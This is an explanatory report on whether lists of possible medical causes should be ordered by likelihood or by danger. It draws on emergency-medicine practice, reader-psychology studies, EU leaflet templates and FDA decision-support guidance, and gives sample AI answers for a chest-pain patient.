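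Validated decision rules can also limit testing. Croskerry writes that one goal of developing them is to reduce doctors' bias toward worst-case diagnoses and so use resources better. Samuels and colleagues report that patients whom one chest-pain pathway classifies as low-risk have a 0.4% chance of a major cardiac event. That is well within the professional standard, but half of their respondents accept at most 0.1%. Good rules aren't available for every disease. *Evaluation of the Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Risk Prediction Tool* found only one score sensitive enough to identify patients who need no further testing for an aortic syndrome.

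More testing doesn't always reduce missed diagnoses. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that efforts to find more spinal abscesses increased testing without improving accuracy. They also describe 21 California emergency departments where doctors treating headaches did more scans of blood vessels and fewer spinal taps, with no change in how often they missed meningitis or bleeding around the brain.

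### Thinking, testing and speaking

"Worst first" can mean thinking of the worst possibility first, testing for it first, or mentioning it first. There is a strong case for thinking of it first, because a doctor can't diagnose a condition that never comes to mind. SAEM describes a man who has a headache and nausea in winter, both worse in the morning. A doctor who doesn't think of carbon monoxide may send him back to the house where he is being poisoned. A doctor can consider the possibility in a few seconds, and an AI system can check a long list of must-not-miss conditions with very little computation.

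Thinking of a danger can still distort a doctor's estimate of its probability. Croskerry warns that a doctor who treats every explanation on a list as equally likely will test too often for embolism. In the chest-pain example, a doctor making that mistake would give each of the five causes a probability of 20%, which is five times too high for dissection. Doctors' estimates also change with recent experience. Helman and Helman describe a "vigilance pendulum", in which a doctor who misses an embolism orders many more scans for it, then relaxes after a run of negative results until the next miss.

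Whether a doctor tests for possible conditions, and in what order, depends on the action threshold and on how long each check takes. The condition a doctor considers first may need no test, or may need one only after a quicker check for something else.

The argument for worst-first practice is about what the doctor does, so it gives weaker support for mentioning the worst possibility first to the patient. An alarming first item may affect a patient very differently than it would a colleague. The exception is when the patient has to act immediately. Someone with sudden, tearing chest pain needs to hear "call an ambulance now" before any list of causes, whether or not aortic dissection is the most likely explanation.

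Clinicians can keep these decisions separate with a two-part list. SAEM tells students to list all the likely diagnoses and all the potentially life-threatening ones, even uncommon ones. For the chest-pain patient, the likely diagnoses would be reflux, muscle pain and coronary syndrome, and the diagnoses to rule out would be coronary syndrome, embolism and dissection. Coronary syndrome belongs in both parts because it is both fairly likely and dangerous. Helman and Helman recommend note templates prefilled with the dangerous diagnoses for each complaint, and want doctors to record why they decided not to pursue one. The doctor might write "normal D-dimer, no scan" beside dissection, for example. If the patient goes home, the doctor can also use the dangerous diagnoses to decide which warning signs to explain, such as pain that suddenly becomes severe or spreads to the back.

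## How the order of a list affects its readers

Emergency doctors who put the worst possibility first know why it is there, but a patient who reads the same list without an explanation of its order has to guess. The order can also affect how much attention each item gets and how probable it seems, even if the reader never wonders what the order means.

### What readers think the order means

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from web searches. *Captions and Biases in Diagnostic Search* (White and Horvitz, 2013) reports that about 25% of web searchers said they read the results of a symptom search as a ranking of diseases by likelihood. Search engines rank pages mainly by relevance, which has little to do with how common a disease is, so the order of the results is a poor guide to likelihood.

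If the same share of people read an AI adviser's list this way, a list in severity order would lead about 250 of every 1,000 chest-pain patients to think a dissection was the most likely cause, though only 40 of them have one in the example. The share could be higher for an adviser than for a search engine, because the adviser lists causes instead of web pages and answers a question about what is wrong.

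Experiments that directly test how readers interpret the order of a list are hard to find. A good one would show people the same unlabeled list in different orders and ask which item seemed most likely, most dangerous and most urgent. Without such results, a writer shouldn't assume that readers will recognize how a list is ordered.

Indirect evidence suggests that people treat the arrangement of words as a clue to frequency. *Is it a judgment of representativeness?* describes three experiments, with 1,136 participants, on a well-known puzzle about the order in which boys and girls are born in a family. All the birth orders are equally probable, but most people think the less typical-looking one is rarer. When the researchers reversed the direction of the comparison, participants judged the less typical-looking order to be more common. They seem to have inferred which was more common from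 the way the question compared the two. Reading a list of five diseases is a different task, but readers may make a similar inference.

Position also affects readers when the order is random. Milwaukee Public Media (2015) reported on a study of lists of economics papers, in which the papers listed first by chance got far more clicks and downloads. An account of the research on VoxEU adds that experts showed the effect too. For downloads, being first helped more in longer lists, so the first of ten possible causes may stand out more than the first of three. In a philosophy paper, Whiteley (2024) argues that mentioning one thing before another makes the first more salient, and that this is likely to influence how readers think about the subject.

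Frightening content can attract attention from any position in a list. White and Horvitz found that people were more likely to examine and click on search results whose captions contained terms such as "heart attack" or "medical emergency", regardless of rank. Readers may therefore notice dissection before the other possibilities even when an adviser lists it last.

### Does it matter whether benefits or risks come first?

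Most experiments on order in medical information concern treatments, not possible causes. They test whether people like a drug more when they read about its benefits before its risks. Researchers have found both *primacy effects*, where the earliest information has the most influence on a judgment, and *recency effects*, where the latest does.

De Almeida Neto, Chen and Chan (2002), in *"Order effect" in the provision of medication information*, gave 804 university students a three-sentence description of a fictitious diabetes drug. One version began with the benefits, such as lower sugar levels and more energy, and ended with nausea and headache. The other reversed the order. On a seven-point scale, students who read the benefits first rated the drug 4.43 on average, compared with 3.70 for those who read the side effects first. They also said they were more likely to take it (4.23 against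 3.54). Both differences were moderate, about half a standard deviation.

An experiment with patients in a doctor's waiting room found the reverse, that the information read last had more influence. *Understanding the effect of information presentation order and orientation on information search*, by Heard, Rakow and Foulsham, describes this experiment, in which Bergus, Levin and Elstein asked patients to rate aspirin treatment before and after reading about its risks and benefits. The average rating fell by 10.9 points out of 100 when the risks came last and by 5.2 when the benefits came last. Patients who read the benefits last were more than twice as likely to consent to treatment. A randomized trial in women at high risk of breast cancer found a similar recency effect for the drug tamoxifen.

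The difference may come from when people have to give an opinion. Heard and colleagues cite a theory by the psychologists Hogarth and Einhorn that people who update an opinion step by step give more weight to the latest information, while people who give an opinion only at the end are more likely to use the first information as an anchor. The theory fits both results, because the waiting-room patients had stated an opinion before they read about the treatment, whereas the students rated the diabetes drug only after reading the whole description.

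Heard and colleagues then tested the effect in a more realistic format. In two experiments, with 108 and 44 students, they used a table to present three benefits and three risks for each of four treatments. The students could read the table in any order before rating the treatment. Whether the benefits or the risks came first had no consistent effect on the ratings. The order made a clear difference for a blood-pressure drug in the first experiment, but not in the second.

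Order did affect how the students divided their reading time. In the second experiment, the researchers tracked eye movements and found that students usually read one whole block before the other, starting at the top or left. When the benefits came first, students spent about half their time on each block. When the risks came first, they spent about 60% of their time on the risks. Students who spent more time on the benefits gave slightly higher ratings, after adjustment for the other eye-movement measures. Readers could probably keep all six short items in mind, and Heard and colleagues expect stronger effects in longer tables.

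The experiment closest to a comparison of severity order with its reverse also found no clear effect. Cheung, Wee and colleagues (2010), in *Risk communication in clinical trials*, described a hypothetical painkiller trial to 240 cancer and arthritis patients in Singapore. Half saw the side effects listed from mild to severe, and half from severe to mild. Of those who saw mild effects first, 36.7% were willing to join the trial, compared with 32.5% of those who saw severe effects first, a difference that chance could easily produce. But with 120 patients in each group, the results are compatible with mild-first order doing anything from lowering willingness by 8 percentage points to raising it by 16. The researchers also assigned patients to groups in a fixed sequence instead of at random, and measured willingness to join, not how likely each side effect seemed.

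Time pressure may also change the effect of order. In *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, participants chose between a sure option and a risky one. They chose the risky option more often when it came first if they had to hurry, but more often when it came second if they didn't. The order of an adviser's list might therefore affect someone reading it in an emergency differently from someone reading it at leisure.

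Researchers can't yet reliably predict whether the first or last item in a list will have more influence, so relying on order alone to steer a reader toward or away from an action would be unwise. There is more consistent evidence that order affects what readers pay attention to.

### How severity affects perceived probability

People judge how common something is by how readily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. A severe possibility can therefore seem more probable simply because it comes to mind easily. White and Horvitz (2009) warn that web pages describing worst-case scenarios without clear information about likelihood may make people think those scenarios are more probable.

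Lauckner and Hsieh (2013), in *The Presentation of Health-Related Search Results*, tested whether presentation alone can have such an effect. They asked 274 students to imagine having chest pain, headaches, abdominal pain and muscle twitches, and to look for the cause on a page of ten search results for each symptom. Either many or few of the results mentioned a serious illness, and these appeared at either the top or the bottom of the page. The linked pages contained the same information in every version. Every page about brain tumors, for example, described them as rare.

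The position of the serious results affected how susceptible the students felt to the illness, and the number of serious results affected how severe they thought the symptom was. Students who gave higher ratings for susceptibility or severity also felt more frightened and overwhelmed. Lauckner and Hsieh had expected position to affect severity and number to affect susceptibility, so the mechanism is uncertain. The students were also healthy and only imagining a symptom. Still, the experiment shows that order can affect how probable an illness seems even when the facts stay the same. Lauckner and Hsieh also cite earlier research in which people were more likely to go on to search for a serious illness if a web page mentioned a serious explanation before a benign one.

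The number of mentions can be as misleading as the order. *Cyberchondria* (White and Horvitz, 2008) compared how often web pages mentioned a symptom with one serious cause and with two common, harmless ones. The table gives the serious cause's share of these mentions in a large sample of the web, in the top 100 results from a general search engine, and in the top 100 from a medical site.

| Symptom | Serious cause | Sample of the web | General search | Medical site |
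|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | Brain tumor | 3% | 26% | 0% |
| Muscle twitches | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | 7% | 50% | 0% |
| Chest pain | Heart attack | 15% | 37% | 10% |

Someone who took search results for headaches as a guide to probability would conclude that brain tumors cause about a quarter of headaches. Yet headaches are extremely common, and only about one American in 10,000 develops a brain tumor each year. An AI adviser answering a question about chest pain can similarly exaggerate the risk of aortic dissection by giving it a long paragraph of symptoms, tests and warnings while giving reflux one line, even if it lists reflux first.

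Words for probability can distort the reader's estimate further. A European guideline defines five terms for the frequency of drug side effects, from "very rare" (fewer than 1 in 10,000 people) to "very common" (more than 10%). *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients* (2002) reports four studies in which more than 750 people estimated their chance of a side effect from either words or numbers. The words led to "gross overestimation of risk".

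By these definitions, a 4% chance of dissection is "common", because that term covers chances from 1% to 10%. A patient who read that dissection was a common cause of pain like theirs would probably assume the chance was much higher.

Cheung and colleagues gave patients numerical risks and asked which of the five terms best fitted each. The guideline calls a risk of 1 in 200 "uncommon", but 45% of the patients chose "common" and 29% chose "uncommon". For 1 in 4,000, which the guideline calls "rare", patients most often chose "uncommon". Patients who use the words this way would underestimate a risk of 1 in 200 if a leaflet described it as uncommon.

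The two results come from different tasks, which may explain why they seem to conflict. Cheung and colleagues' patients saw all five terms together and could compare them, while someone reading about a single side effect usually sees only one. A term's meaning may therefore depend on the terms around it, and an adviser that calls one item "possible" and another "unlikely" can't assume the reader will infer the intended probabilities.

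The same word can also suggest a different probability when the outcome is graver. People know that doctors soften bad news, so a patient who hears "it's possible that you have cancer" may suspect that the doctor thinks cancer is likely, but take "it's possible that you've pulled a muscle" at face value. But a patient who knows that a disease is rare may read "possible" as a smaller chance. For dissection, which is both grave and rare, these two effects push the reader's estimate in opposite directions. If an adviser writes "possible" beside both muscle pain and dissection, the reader can't tell that one is more than four times as probable as the other.

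### Do suggested diagnoses help doctors?

Lists of possible causes can help doctors make more accurate diagnoses. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that gives general practitioners (GPs) a list of possible diagnoses at the start of a consultation. In a 2017 simulation, 34 GPs each saw 12 actors playing patients, six without the program and six with it. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 49.5% to 58%, with no significant increase in consultation length or the number of tests.

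The program put common diagnoses first, then uncommon ones, then rare ones, according to how often each occurs in the population. The initial order within each band was random. The program updated the order as the doctor entered symptoms.

This simulation compared GPs' results with a list only to their results without one, so it shows the value of having a list but not of this order. No GP saw the same diagnoses ordered by severity or alphabetically. The program also required GPs to record symptoms during the consultation, which most of them otherwise did only at the end, and that could have helped too.

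An earlier experiment suggests that a list can help without any meaningful order. In it, 297 GPs diagnosed nine simulated patients. One group saw a list of suggested diagnoses before asking any questions. The researchers randomized the order for each doctor because they worried that doctors might ignore diagnoses low on the list. This group was right 69% of the time, compared with 63% for doctors without a list. A third group, which saw suggestions only after giving a first diagnosis, was right 65% of the time, not reliably better than doctors without a list. The timing of a list may therefore matter more than its order.

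The contents of a list matter too. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (2021), Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues asked 90 medical students in Berlin to diagnose six simulated patients with shortness of breath. Some students had an alphabetical list of 17 diagnoses, which included the correct answer for half of the cases. They were right in 75% of those cases and 43% of the others. Students without a list were right in 49%. The difference between 43% and 49% could easily be chance, but there was no sign that the list helped when it lacked the correct answer.

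Kourtidis and colleagues tried to find out why early suggestions work. They expected a list to make doctors less certain of their first diagnosis and more willing to change it. In their first experiment, 194 GPs read two short cases, one with an alphabetical list of about 20 diagnoses and one without. They changed their first diagnosis in 50% of cases with the list and 47% of cases without it, not a significant difference. Some doctors complained that the list was long, distracting and confusing. A second experiment, with 248 GPs and a shorter list of 12 diagnoses, also found no effect on how often doctors changed their minds.

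One possible reason is that doctors were looking for their own diagnosis on the list and taking its presence as confirmation. In a third experiment, the researchers removed the most likely diagnosis from the list and recruited new doctors. Of the doctors who had started with that diagnosis, 18.9% changed it, compared with 9.4% of those whose list had included it and 18.0% of those who had no list. These groups were recruited at different times, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment. But it suggests that a list can strengthen a belief its reader already holds, wherever that belief appears in the order. A patient who is already convinced of having a heart attack may find confirmation in a list that puts heart attack third.

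### When a list frightens its reader

White and Horvitz define *cyberchondria* as an unfounded increase in worry about common symptoms after reading search results and other web pages. Their 2008 study examined search records from 8,732 people who had agreed to share their browsing data and had searched for a common symptom such as headache or fatigue. Of 11,158 search sessions that included a symptom, 5.3% moved on to a serious illness or a more alarming version of the symptom, and 7.4% moved on to a common explanation. The software detected no change in the rest.

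These figures are probably too low. The researchers read 250 of the sessions with no apparent change and found that about 31% included a serious illness that the software had missed. With these added, about a third of all sessions would involve a serious illness. However, this count includes some sessions in which the person searched for the illness before the symptom, or for both at once, so the search results may not have prompted the concern.

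The records also don't show whether people were anxious or just curious. White and Horvitz surveyed 515 Microsoft employees who had searched for health information, and 21% said that searches for basic symptoms or conditions often or always led them to read about serious illnesses. 39% had at some time worried that they had a serious condition when they didn't. Respondents rated their own health anxiety below 3 out of 10 on average, so these experiences are not limited to people who constantly worry about their health. Only about one in ten of the employees who received the survey completed it, and those who had had such experiences may have been more likely to respond.

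Some people may be more prone to this than others. Of the 700 people in the search records who moved on to either a serious illness or a common explanation at least once, only 21 did both. Those who moved on to serious illnesses also searched for medical information more often overall. A list ordered by severity could therefore be useful to one reader and very upsetting to another.

A ranking system that learns from its readers can make the problem worse. White and Horvitz (2013) explain that alarming captions attract clicks, and search engines use clicks to decide which results to rank highly. Frightening results then move up the list and attract more clicks. White and Horvitz suggest giving less weight to clicks that seem to come from health anxiety. An AI developer that ranked possible causes by how often users asked about them next could create the same cycle, in which dissection moves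 up the list because it frightens people.

*Interactions between Health Searchers and Search Engines* reports that medically concerned users were especially likely to click on worrying pages, but that viewing such pages may reduce their use of health care for a short time. The researchers found this surprising. If this is true, putting the worst possibility first, which is usually done to get people to the hospital, could sometimes keep them away.

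All these figures come from search engines, so they don't show how often a chatbot's list has the same effect. White and Horvitz attributed much of the problem to short queries, which gave a search engine little information about the person, and to the engine's inability to reason about probabilities. A chatbot can ask a 25-year-old with chest pain about age, risk factors and the type of pain, then explain that a heart attack is unlikely. It can also answer an anxious person's questions about the same rare disease for hours, mentioning the disease each time.

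White and Horvitz think the danger is that people see a serious disease without clear information about how likely it is. They don't recommend hiding such diseases, since they accept that considering an unlikely one can be rational.

### When a list falsely reassures its reader

A list that starts with a harmless cause can reassure readers too much. In the chest-pain example, someone who reads only "reflux", or treats it as the adviser's conclusion, may take an antacid and go to bed despite a 30% chance of a serious cause.

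The second experiment by Kourtidis and colleagues provides some evidence that a harmless explanation is harder to abandon than a serious one. Each GP read short cases that suggested either a benign or a serious diagnosis. For chest pain, the benign diagnosis was muscle or joint pain and the serious one was angina. For constipation, they were irritable bowel syndrome and bowel cancer. The GPs could then request up to seven more facts about the patient. These facts were the same in both versions, and the researchers chose them to favor neither diagnosis.

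After seeing this information, doctors who had started with a benign diagnosis became more certain of it, by an average of 1.24 points on a ten-point scale, while those who had started with a serious one became less certain, by 0.41 points. The odds that a doctor would change a serious first diagnosis were 2.5 times the odds for a benign one. In the constipation case, doctors who suspected irritable bowel syndrome gave the facts an average rating of 7.3 out of 10 for how well they supported that diagnosis. The same facts got an average of 3.2 for bowel cancer.

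Part of this difference may be sensible, because benign conditions are more common in general practice and some of the "neutral" facts, such as no blood in the stool, do count slightly against cancer. The doctors also made the first diagnosis themselves rather than reading it at the top of someone else's list. But if patients respond the same way, one who sees reflux listed first may interpret every uneventful hour as further proof of reflux, even though the pain of a heart attack or embolism can also come and go.

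A list can also make readers more confident without making them more accurate. In the experiment by Kämmer and colleagues, students whose list didn't contain the correct diagnosis were no more accurate than students without a list, but their average confidence was 68 on a scale from 10 to 100, compared with 59. The researchers had warned them that the list might not include the answer. A patient who sees five plausible causes may similarly assume that the adviser has considered everything.

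Which of the two harms is greater depends partly on how many readers are seriously ill. If severity order leads more people to go to a hospital whether or not they are seriously ill, it causes about two unnecessary visits for each useful one among patients like the one in the chest-pain example. In a group where only 1% have a serious cause, it causes 99 unnecessary visits for each useful one. An AI adviser may have readers from both groups.

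## Telling the reader how a list is ordered

Some readers assume any list of causes is ranked by likelihood, even when it isn't. An adviser can prevent this mistake by stating how the list is ordered, showing probability and severity in separate columns, splitting the list into two labeled parts, or letting the reader change the order.

### Four ways to show the order

The simplest choice is a sentence such as "These are in order of likelihood, not danger", which takes a few seconds to read and still works when software reads the answer aloud. The words "not danger" rule out the most harmful misreading. Some readers will skip the introduction, so it helps to repeat the principle in the items themselves. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), a research system called AMIE tells an actor playing a patient with chest pain that "the most likely cause" is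 musculoskeletal, and that pain can come from other parts of the body "in rare cases". Those phrases show how likely each explanation is, wherever it appears in the list. AMIE also mentions tests that could "rule out other potential causes", but doesn't name those causes.

Even when a model's prompt specifies how to order a list, the reader will know the order only if the answer states it. *MeDxAgent* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that consults several AI specialists. The prompt for its cardiologist requires exactly three diagnoses, "ranked from most to least likely", each with a confidence score from 0 to 100. The prompt also instructs the model to consider emergencies such as dissection, but the model could do so and still leave an unlikely emergency off a list of three.

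Separate columns give the reader the most information. Someone who sees that dissection has a 4% probability and a 50% risk of death or cardiac arrest is unlikely to confuse the two. But the adviser needs numbers for both columns, and the severity column needs a caption. Humpherys and Jones point out that their risks apply only as long as the AI's output doesn't change the care that patients receive. If a tool gets people with dissections to surgery sooner, the risk listed in its severity column will become too high.

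Labels are a simpler alternative to a severity column. *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors' Reasoning* (2022) presents a program that questions patients and revises its list of conditions after each answer, with "(severe)" after the dangerous ones. For one patient with violent, knife-like pain, eight of the first eleven conditions have this label, so it does little to direct the reader's attention. Stable angina, a predictable chest pain that comes with exertion, has the same label as a heart attack.

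With a two-part list, the writer doesn't have to choose a single ordering principle, and the headings show why each item is there. The writer still needs a rule for what goes in the part for dangerous causes, or it will grow so long that readers skip it.

Letting readers change the order suits an audience with different needs. A doctor could sort the possible causes of a symptom by likelihood, and a patient could sort them by urgency. But someone with severe chest pain won't stop to re-sort a list, so the default order still has to be safe. In a chat, a model asked to reorder the list may also change the causes or their probabilities. Software can avoid this by storing one set of estimates and sorting it.

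### The chest-pain answer in two forms

Suppose the chest-pain patient is at home and asks an AI adviser what is wrong. Both answers below start with what to do, then use the hypothetical probabilities from the chest-pain table.

This version is a single list with a sentence naming the order:

> Please get emergency medical care now. About 30 in 100 people with symptoms like yours have a cause that needs urgent treatment, and it takes an examination and tests to tell who they are.
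>
> Here are the possible causes, starting with the most likely. The order does not show how dangerous they are.
>
> 1. Acid reflux: about 52 in 100 people
> 2. Muscle pain in the chest wall: about 18 in 100
> 3. A heart attack or similar heart problem: about 18 in 100 (urgent)
> 4. A blood clot in the lung: about 8 in 100 (urgent)
> 5. A tear in the body's main artery: about 4 in 100 (urgent)

This version is a two-part list:

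> Please get emergency medical care now. Don't wait to find out the cause.
>
> Most likely causes:
>
> - Acid reflux: about 52 in 100 people with symptoms like yours
> - Muscle pain in the chest wall: about 18 in 100
> - A heart attack or similar heart problem: about 18 in 100
>
> Dangerous causes that doctors need to rule out:
>
> - A heart attack or similar heart problem (also listed above)
> - A blood clot in the lung: about 8 in 100
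> - A tear in the body's main artery: about 4 in 100
>
> I listed the second group because these causes need urgent treatment. About 70 in 100 people with symptoms like yours have none of them.

Both answers avoid the phrase "you may have a torn artery", which would be true but is easy to hear as a diagnosis. The patient can tell from "about 4 in 100 people with symptoms like yours" that the other 96 have something else, and from "rule out" that doctors look for the condition without already believing it is there.

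The answers also avoid calling the 30 in 100 a "30% risk", which a frightened reader could mistake for the chance of dying. The propagated risk, which is the risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days, is about 6%. An adviser can give either number but has to say what it measures.

The single list is shorter and makes the probabilities easier to compare. The two-part list is safer for someone who reads only the headings, because they will still see that some of the causes are dangerous. If none of the causes is dangerous, as with most questions about a slow laptop, a single list is better.

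### Side effects for doctors and for patients

This problem has come up in medicine labels for decades, because a drug's most common side effects are rarely its most serious. In the EU, each medicine has a technical summary for health professionals and a leaflet for patients, and the two list side effects in different orders.

For the professional summary, the European Commission recommends a table that sorts side effects first by body system, such as the skin or the liver, and then by frequency, with the most frequent first. Effects in the same system and frequency band are listed from most to least serious. A rare but deadly skin reaction can therefore come below itching.

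The European Medicines Agency's *QRD product information annotated template* tells companies to put the most serious side effects first and prominently in the patient leaflet, with clear instructions about what to do, such as stopping the medicine or getting urgent medical advice. All the other side effects follow. Each part lists its effects from most to least frequent, and no effect appears in both.

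The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, has a similar rule for patients. Its *Best practice guidance on patient information leaflets (PILs)* calls for side effects to be listed "by seriousness and then by frequency". The order therefore differs between information for professionals and information for patients, not between the EU and the UK.

If the causes of chest pain were side effects, and seriousness were measured by the risk each cause poses when present, the European rules would produce these orders. The professional order is not grouped by body system. By the European frequency terms, dissection and embolism are "common" and the other three causes are "very common".

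| Reader | Rule | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | Frequency band, then seriousness | Coronary syndrome, reflux and muscle pain (tied), dissection, embolism |
| Patient | Serious effects by frequency, then the others by frequency | Coronary syndrome, embolism, dissection, reflux, muscle pain |

Reflux is nearly three times as likely as coronary syndrome, but the professional order puts coronary syndrome first because both are "very common" and the more serious cause comes first within a band. Wide bands therefore give seriousness more influence than a reader would expect from the words "frequency first". The patient's order puts all three dangerous causes ahead of reflux.

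MHRA says that grouping by seriousness helps patients understand when to act and what to do, and that they can't follow an arrangement by body system. Professionals probably get a table arranged by body system because they use it to look things up. A doctor whose patient has abnormal liver results can go straight to the liver section to see whether the drug affects the liver and how often, but a patient may not know which body system a symptom belongs to.

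Professionals also learn about the dangers from other parts of the document. The Commission's guideline puts a short summary before the table, covering the most serious or most frequent side effects, or both. Its sample summary lists dizziness and headache, each in about 6% of patients, and then serious liver injury and a dangerous loss of white blood cells, in fewer than 1 in 1,000. A separate section contains warnings, which under EMA's template should generally be in order of their importance for safety. Because the table doesn't have to serve as the warning, it can be in an order convenient for reference.

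An AI adviser could list the same possible causes in different orders for a doctor and a patient. It should tell each of them how their list is ordered, in case the patient shows the answer to the doctor.

### Are these still the current rules?

EMA's page *Product-information (QRD) templates* describes version 10.4 as a minor update that changed contact lists, links and some translations. Version 11 has been through public consultation and is still under revision. The draft keeps the two-part order for patients and also tells companies to state the frequency of each of the most serious effects alongside the instructions on what to do. This is a worthwhile addition, because without a frequency the patient has to guess how likely the danger is.

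The older template that EMA (2005) published included a sentence to explain the professional order in the document itself: "Within each frequency grouping, undesirable effects are presented in order of decreasing seriousness." The draft of version 11 has no such sentence in that section, although the Commission's guideline still calls for the same order. A doctor who doesn't know the guideline may not realize that the order within a frequency grouping means anything.

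EFPIA (2025), the European drug industry's association, asked EMA to standardize how leaflets describe frequencies so that patients who read several leaflets see the same terms. It also wanted companies to be able to use other structures if they test them. The argument for consistency also applies to an AI adviser. If it orders lists by likelihood one day and by danger the next, readers have to set aside the order they learned first, even if the adviser explains the new one.

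EMA has also consulted on adding a short section of key information to the leaflet, and its *Update on QRD template revision and 'Key information section'* summarizes the arguments. Supporters expect the section to make leaflets more focused and help patients make informed decisions. Opponents say that it would add length and repetition, that deciding what counts as "key" is subjective, and that there is little evidence for it. The same objections apply to a summary at the top of an AI answer, especially subjectivity, because the adviser needs some ordering principle to decide what to include.

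### What tests with patients have found

Companies have to consult patients about their leaflets. EMA's template advises against explaining the frequency terms in a key before the list of side effects, because the key takes up space and misled patients in user tests. Instead, it recommends giving the likelihood of side effects in both words and numbers where possible. This is a reason to put probabilities beside the items they describe, though it doesn't show that a sentence naming the order would mislead anyone.

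User tests also showed that patients have trouble with ranges such as "more than 1 in 100 but less than 1 in 10", so leaflets say "up to 1 in 10 people". This wording leaves out the lower limit, so a side effect that occurs in 1.1% of patients sounds as common as one that occurs in 9%. An adviser with a separate estimate for each item can avoid this by writing "about 1 in 100" for the rarer one.

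In 2007, the MHRA surveyed the contractors who run these tests. The contractors reported that long lists of side effects frighten patients and that short bullet points help. They also recommended grouping the effects by seriousness and making clear when patients need to act urgently.

In the usual test of a leaflet, testers interview people one at a time and ask questions about its most important messages. The target is for at least 90% to find the information and 90% of those to understand it, or 81% overall. In practice, a leaflet passes if at least 16 of 20 people find and understand the answer to each question. With so few people, weak leaflets sometimes pass. A message that only 65% of all patients could find and understand would still pass about 12% of the time.

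These tests show whether patients can use one leaflet, but they don't compare it with a leaflet that lists the same side effects in another order. Developers could use the same method to compare formats for AI answers. They could give half of the participants the single list and the other half the two-part list, then ask what they would do next, which cause is most likely and which is most dangerous. For chest pain, the better format might be the one that leads more people to the right action, even if fewer people identify the most likely cause.

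### What the FDA says about prioritized lists

US law exempts some medical software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must work with medical information but not analyze medical images or signals such as electrocardiogram tracings. It must also support a health professional's decisions about care and let the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely mainly on the software. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document, explains how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these conditions. FDA issued it on January 6 and reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction.

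A prioritized list of options can meet the third condition, which concerns supporting decisions. FDA's examples include software that turns a patient's symptoms into a prioritized list of diagnostic tests. FDA does not specify whether priority should be based on likelihood, danger or urgency.

Software that gives a single recommendation is in a less secure regulatory position. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a 2026 commentary by the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger, says the 2022 guidance clearly treated software that gave one specific answer instead of a list as a device. Under the new guidance, such software still fails the third condition, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger observe that FDA can withdraw this concession later.

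For diagnoses, FDA accepts a single recommendation when the alternatives are "highly improbable". "Reflux" would not qualify as the only answer for the chest-pain patient, because the alternatives have a combined probability of 48%. The criterion is harder to apply to a patient with a 97% probability of reflux and a 3% probability of dissection. Dissection is still likely enough to investigate, but someone who looked only at the probabilities might consider a single answer acceptable. "Clinically appropriate" gives a careful developer a reason to consider severity too, but FDA doesn't explain how to weigh it against probability.

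FDA treats risk scores similarly. It doesn't plan to enforce the device rules for a tool that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, or for one that estimates the risk of death within 90 days of a lung transplant. It does plan to enforce them for a tool that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The 30-day risk in the chest-pain example falls between 24 hours and 90 days, and Gonzalez and Newberger find it unclear where the limit is.

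Urgency matters because a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. FDA also warns that *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, increases when people have to act quickly. This bias can lead them to follow bad advice or overlook something the software didn't mention. FDA therefore regulates software that uses electrocardiogram reports and blood results to identify possible heart attacks. A tool that ranks the causes of sudden chest pain would probably be a device for the same reason. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

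Two examples show what FDA means by the basis of a recommendation. In the first, software that ranks approved cancer drugs for a patient qualifies for the exemption. It gives the doctor the basis of the ranking, how the developers selected the studies behind it, which studies best match the patient, and the drugs' warnings and contraindications. In the second, software ranks treatments for depression but doesn't provide the full studies, identify the best matches or give the warnings, and FDA considers it a device.

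The words "most likely first" therefore only partly explain a list's order. For the chest-pain list, an AI adviser might add that it started from how common each cause is in emergency departments and lowered the probability of dissection because the examination was normal. It could also mention any missing test results. FDA suggests putting the information most important to the decision first and making further detail available, so that the reader isn't overwhelmed.

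None of this exempts software that advises patients or their caregivers, which meets the definition of a device. Under other policies, though, FDA doesn't enforce the rules for some lower-risk products. Covington points out that the guidance still focuses only on software for professionals, so FDA's advice on explaining a prioritized list is written for the users best equipped to question the order.

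### Does EU law require an explanation of the order?

Several EU laws require online services to explain their rankings. Regulation 2019/1150, which governs how platforms treat the businesses that depend on them, requires marketplaces and search engines to describe the main parameters of a ranking and their relative importance. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of a package to simplify digital law, but it remains in force unless EU lawmakers adopt the proposal.

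Since May 2022, consumer law has had a similar requirement for services that let shoppers search for products from different sellers. The Digital Services Act, which has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024, requires them to explain the main parameters of the systems that recommend content. If a platform offers several ways to order the content, users must be able to switch between them easily. The proposal to repeal Regulation 2019/1150 would leave both laws in place.

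None of these rules fits a chatbot's list of possible causes well. The list doesn't rank products or websites, and the chatbot sends it to one person instead of publishing it. The rules are more likely to cover a chatbot's web search or shopping results. Under these laws, an adviser that recommends three blood-pressure monitors may therefore have to explain their order, but it can rank five causes of chest pain without explanation.

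Developers' published rules are also general. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks for calibrated uncertainty and for information that users would want even if they didn't ask for it. It also says Claude should direct people to emergency services when a life is at risk. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec ask models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. Neither document has a rule on whether to list possible causes by likelihood, danger or urgency, or on whether to name the order. Both would support telling the chest-pain patient to get help first, but they leave the order of the list to the model's training and to whoever writes the prompt.

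### Is the stated order the real one?

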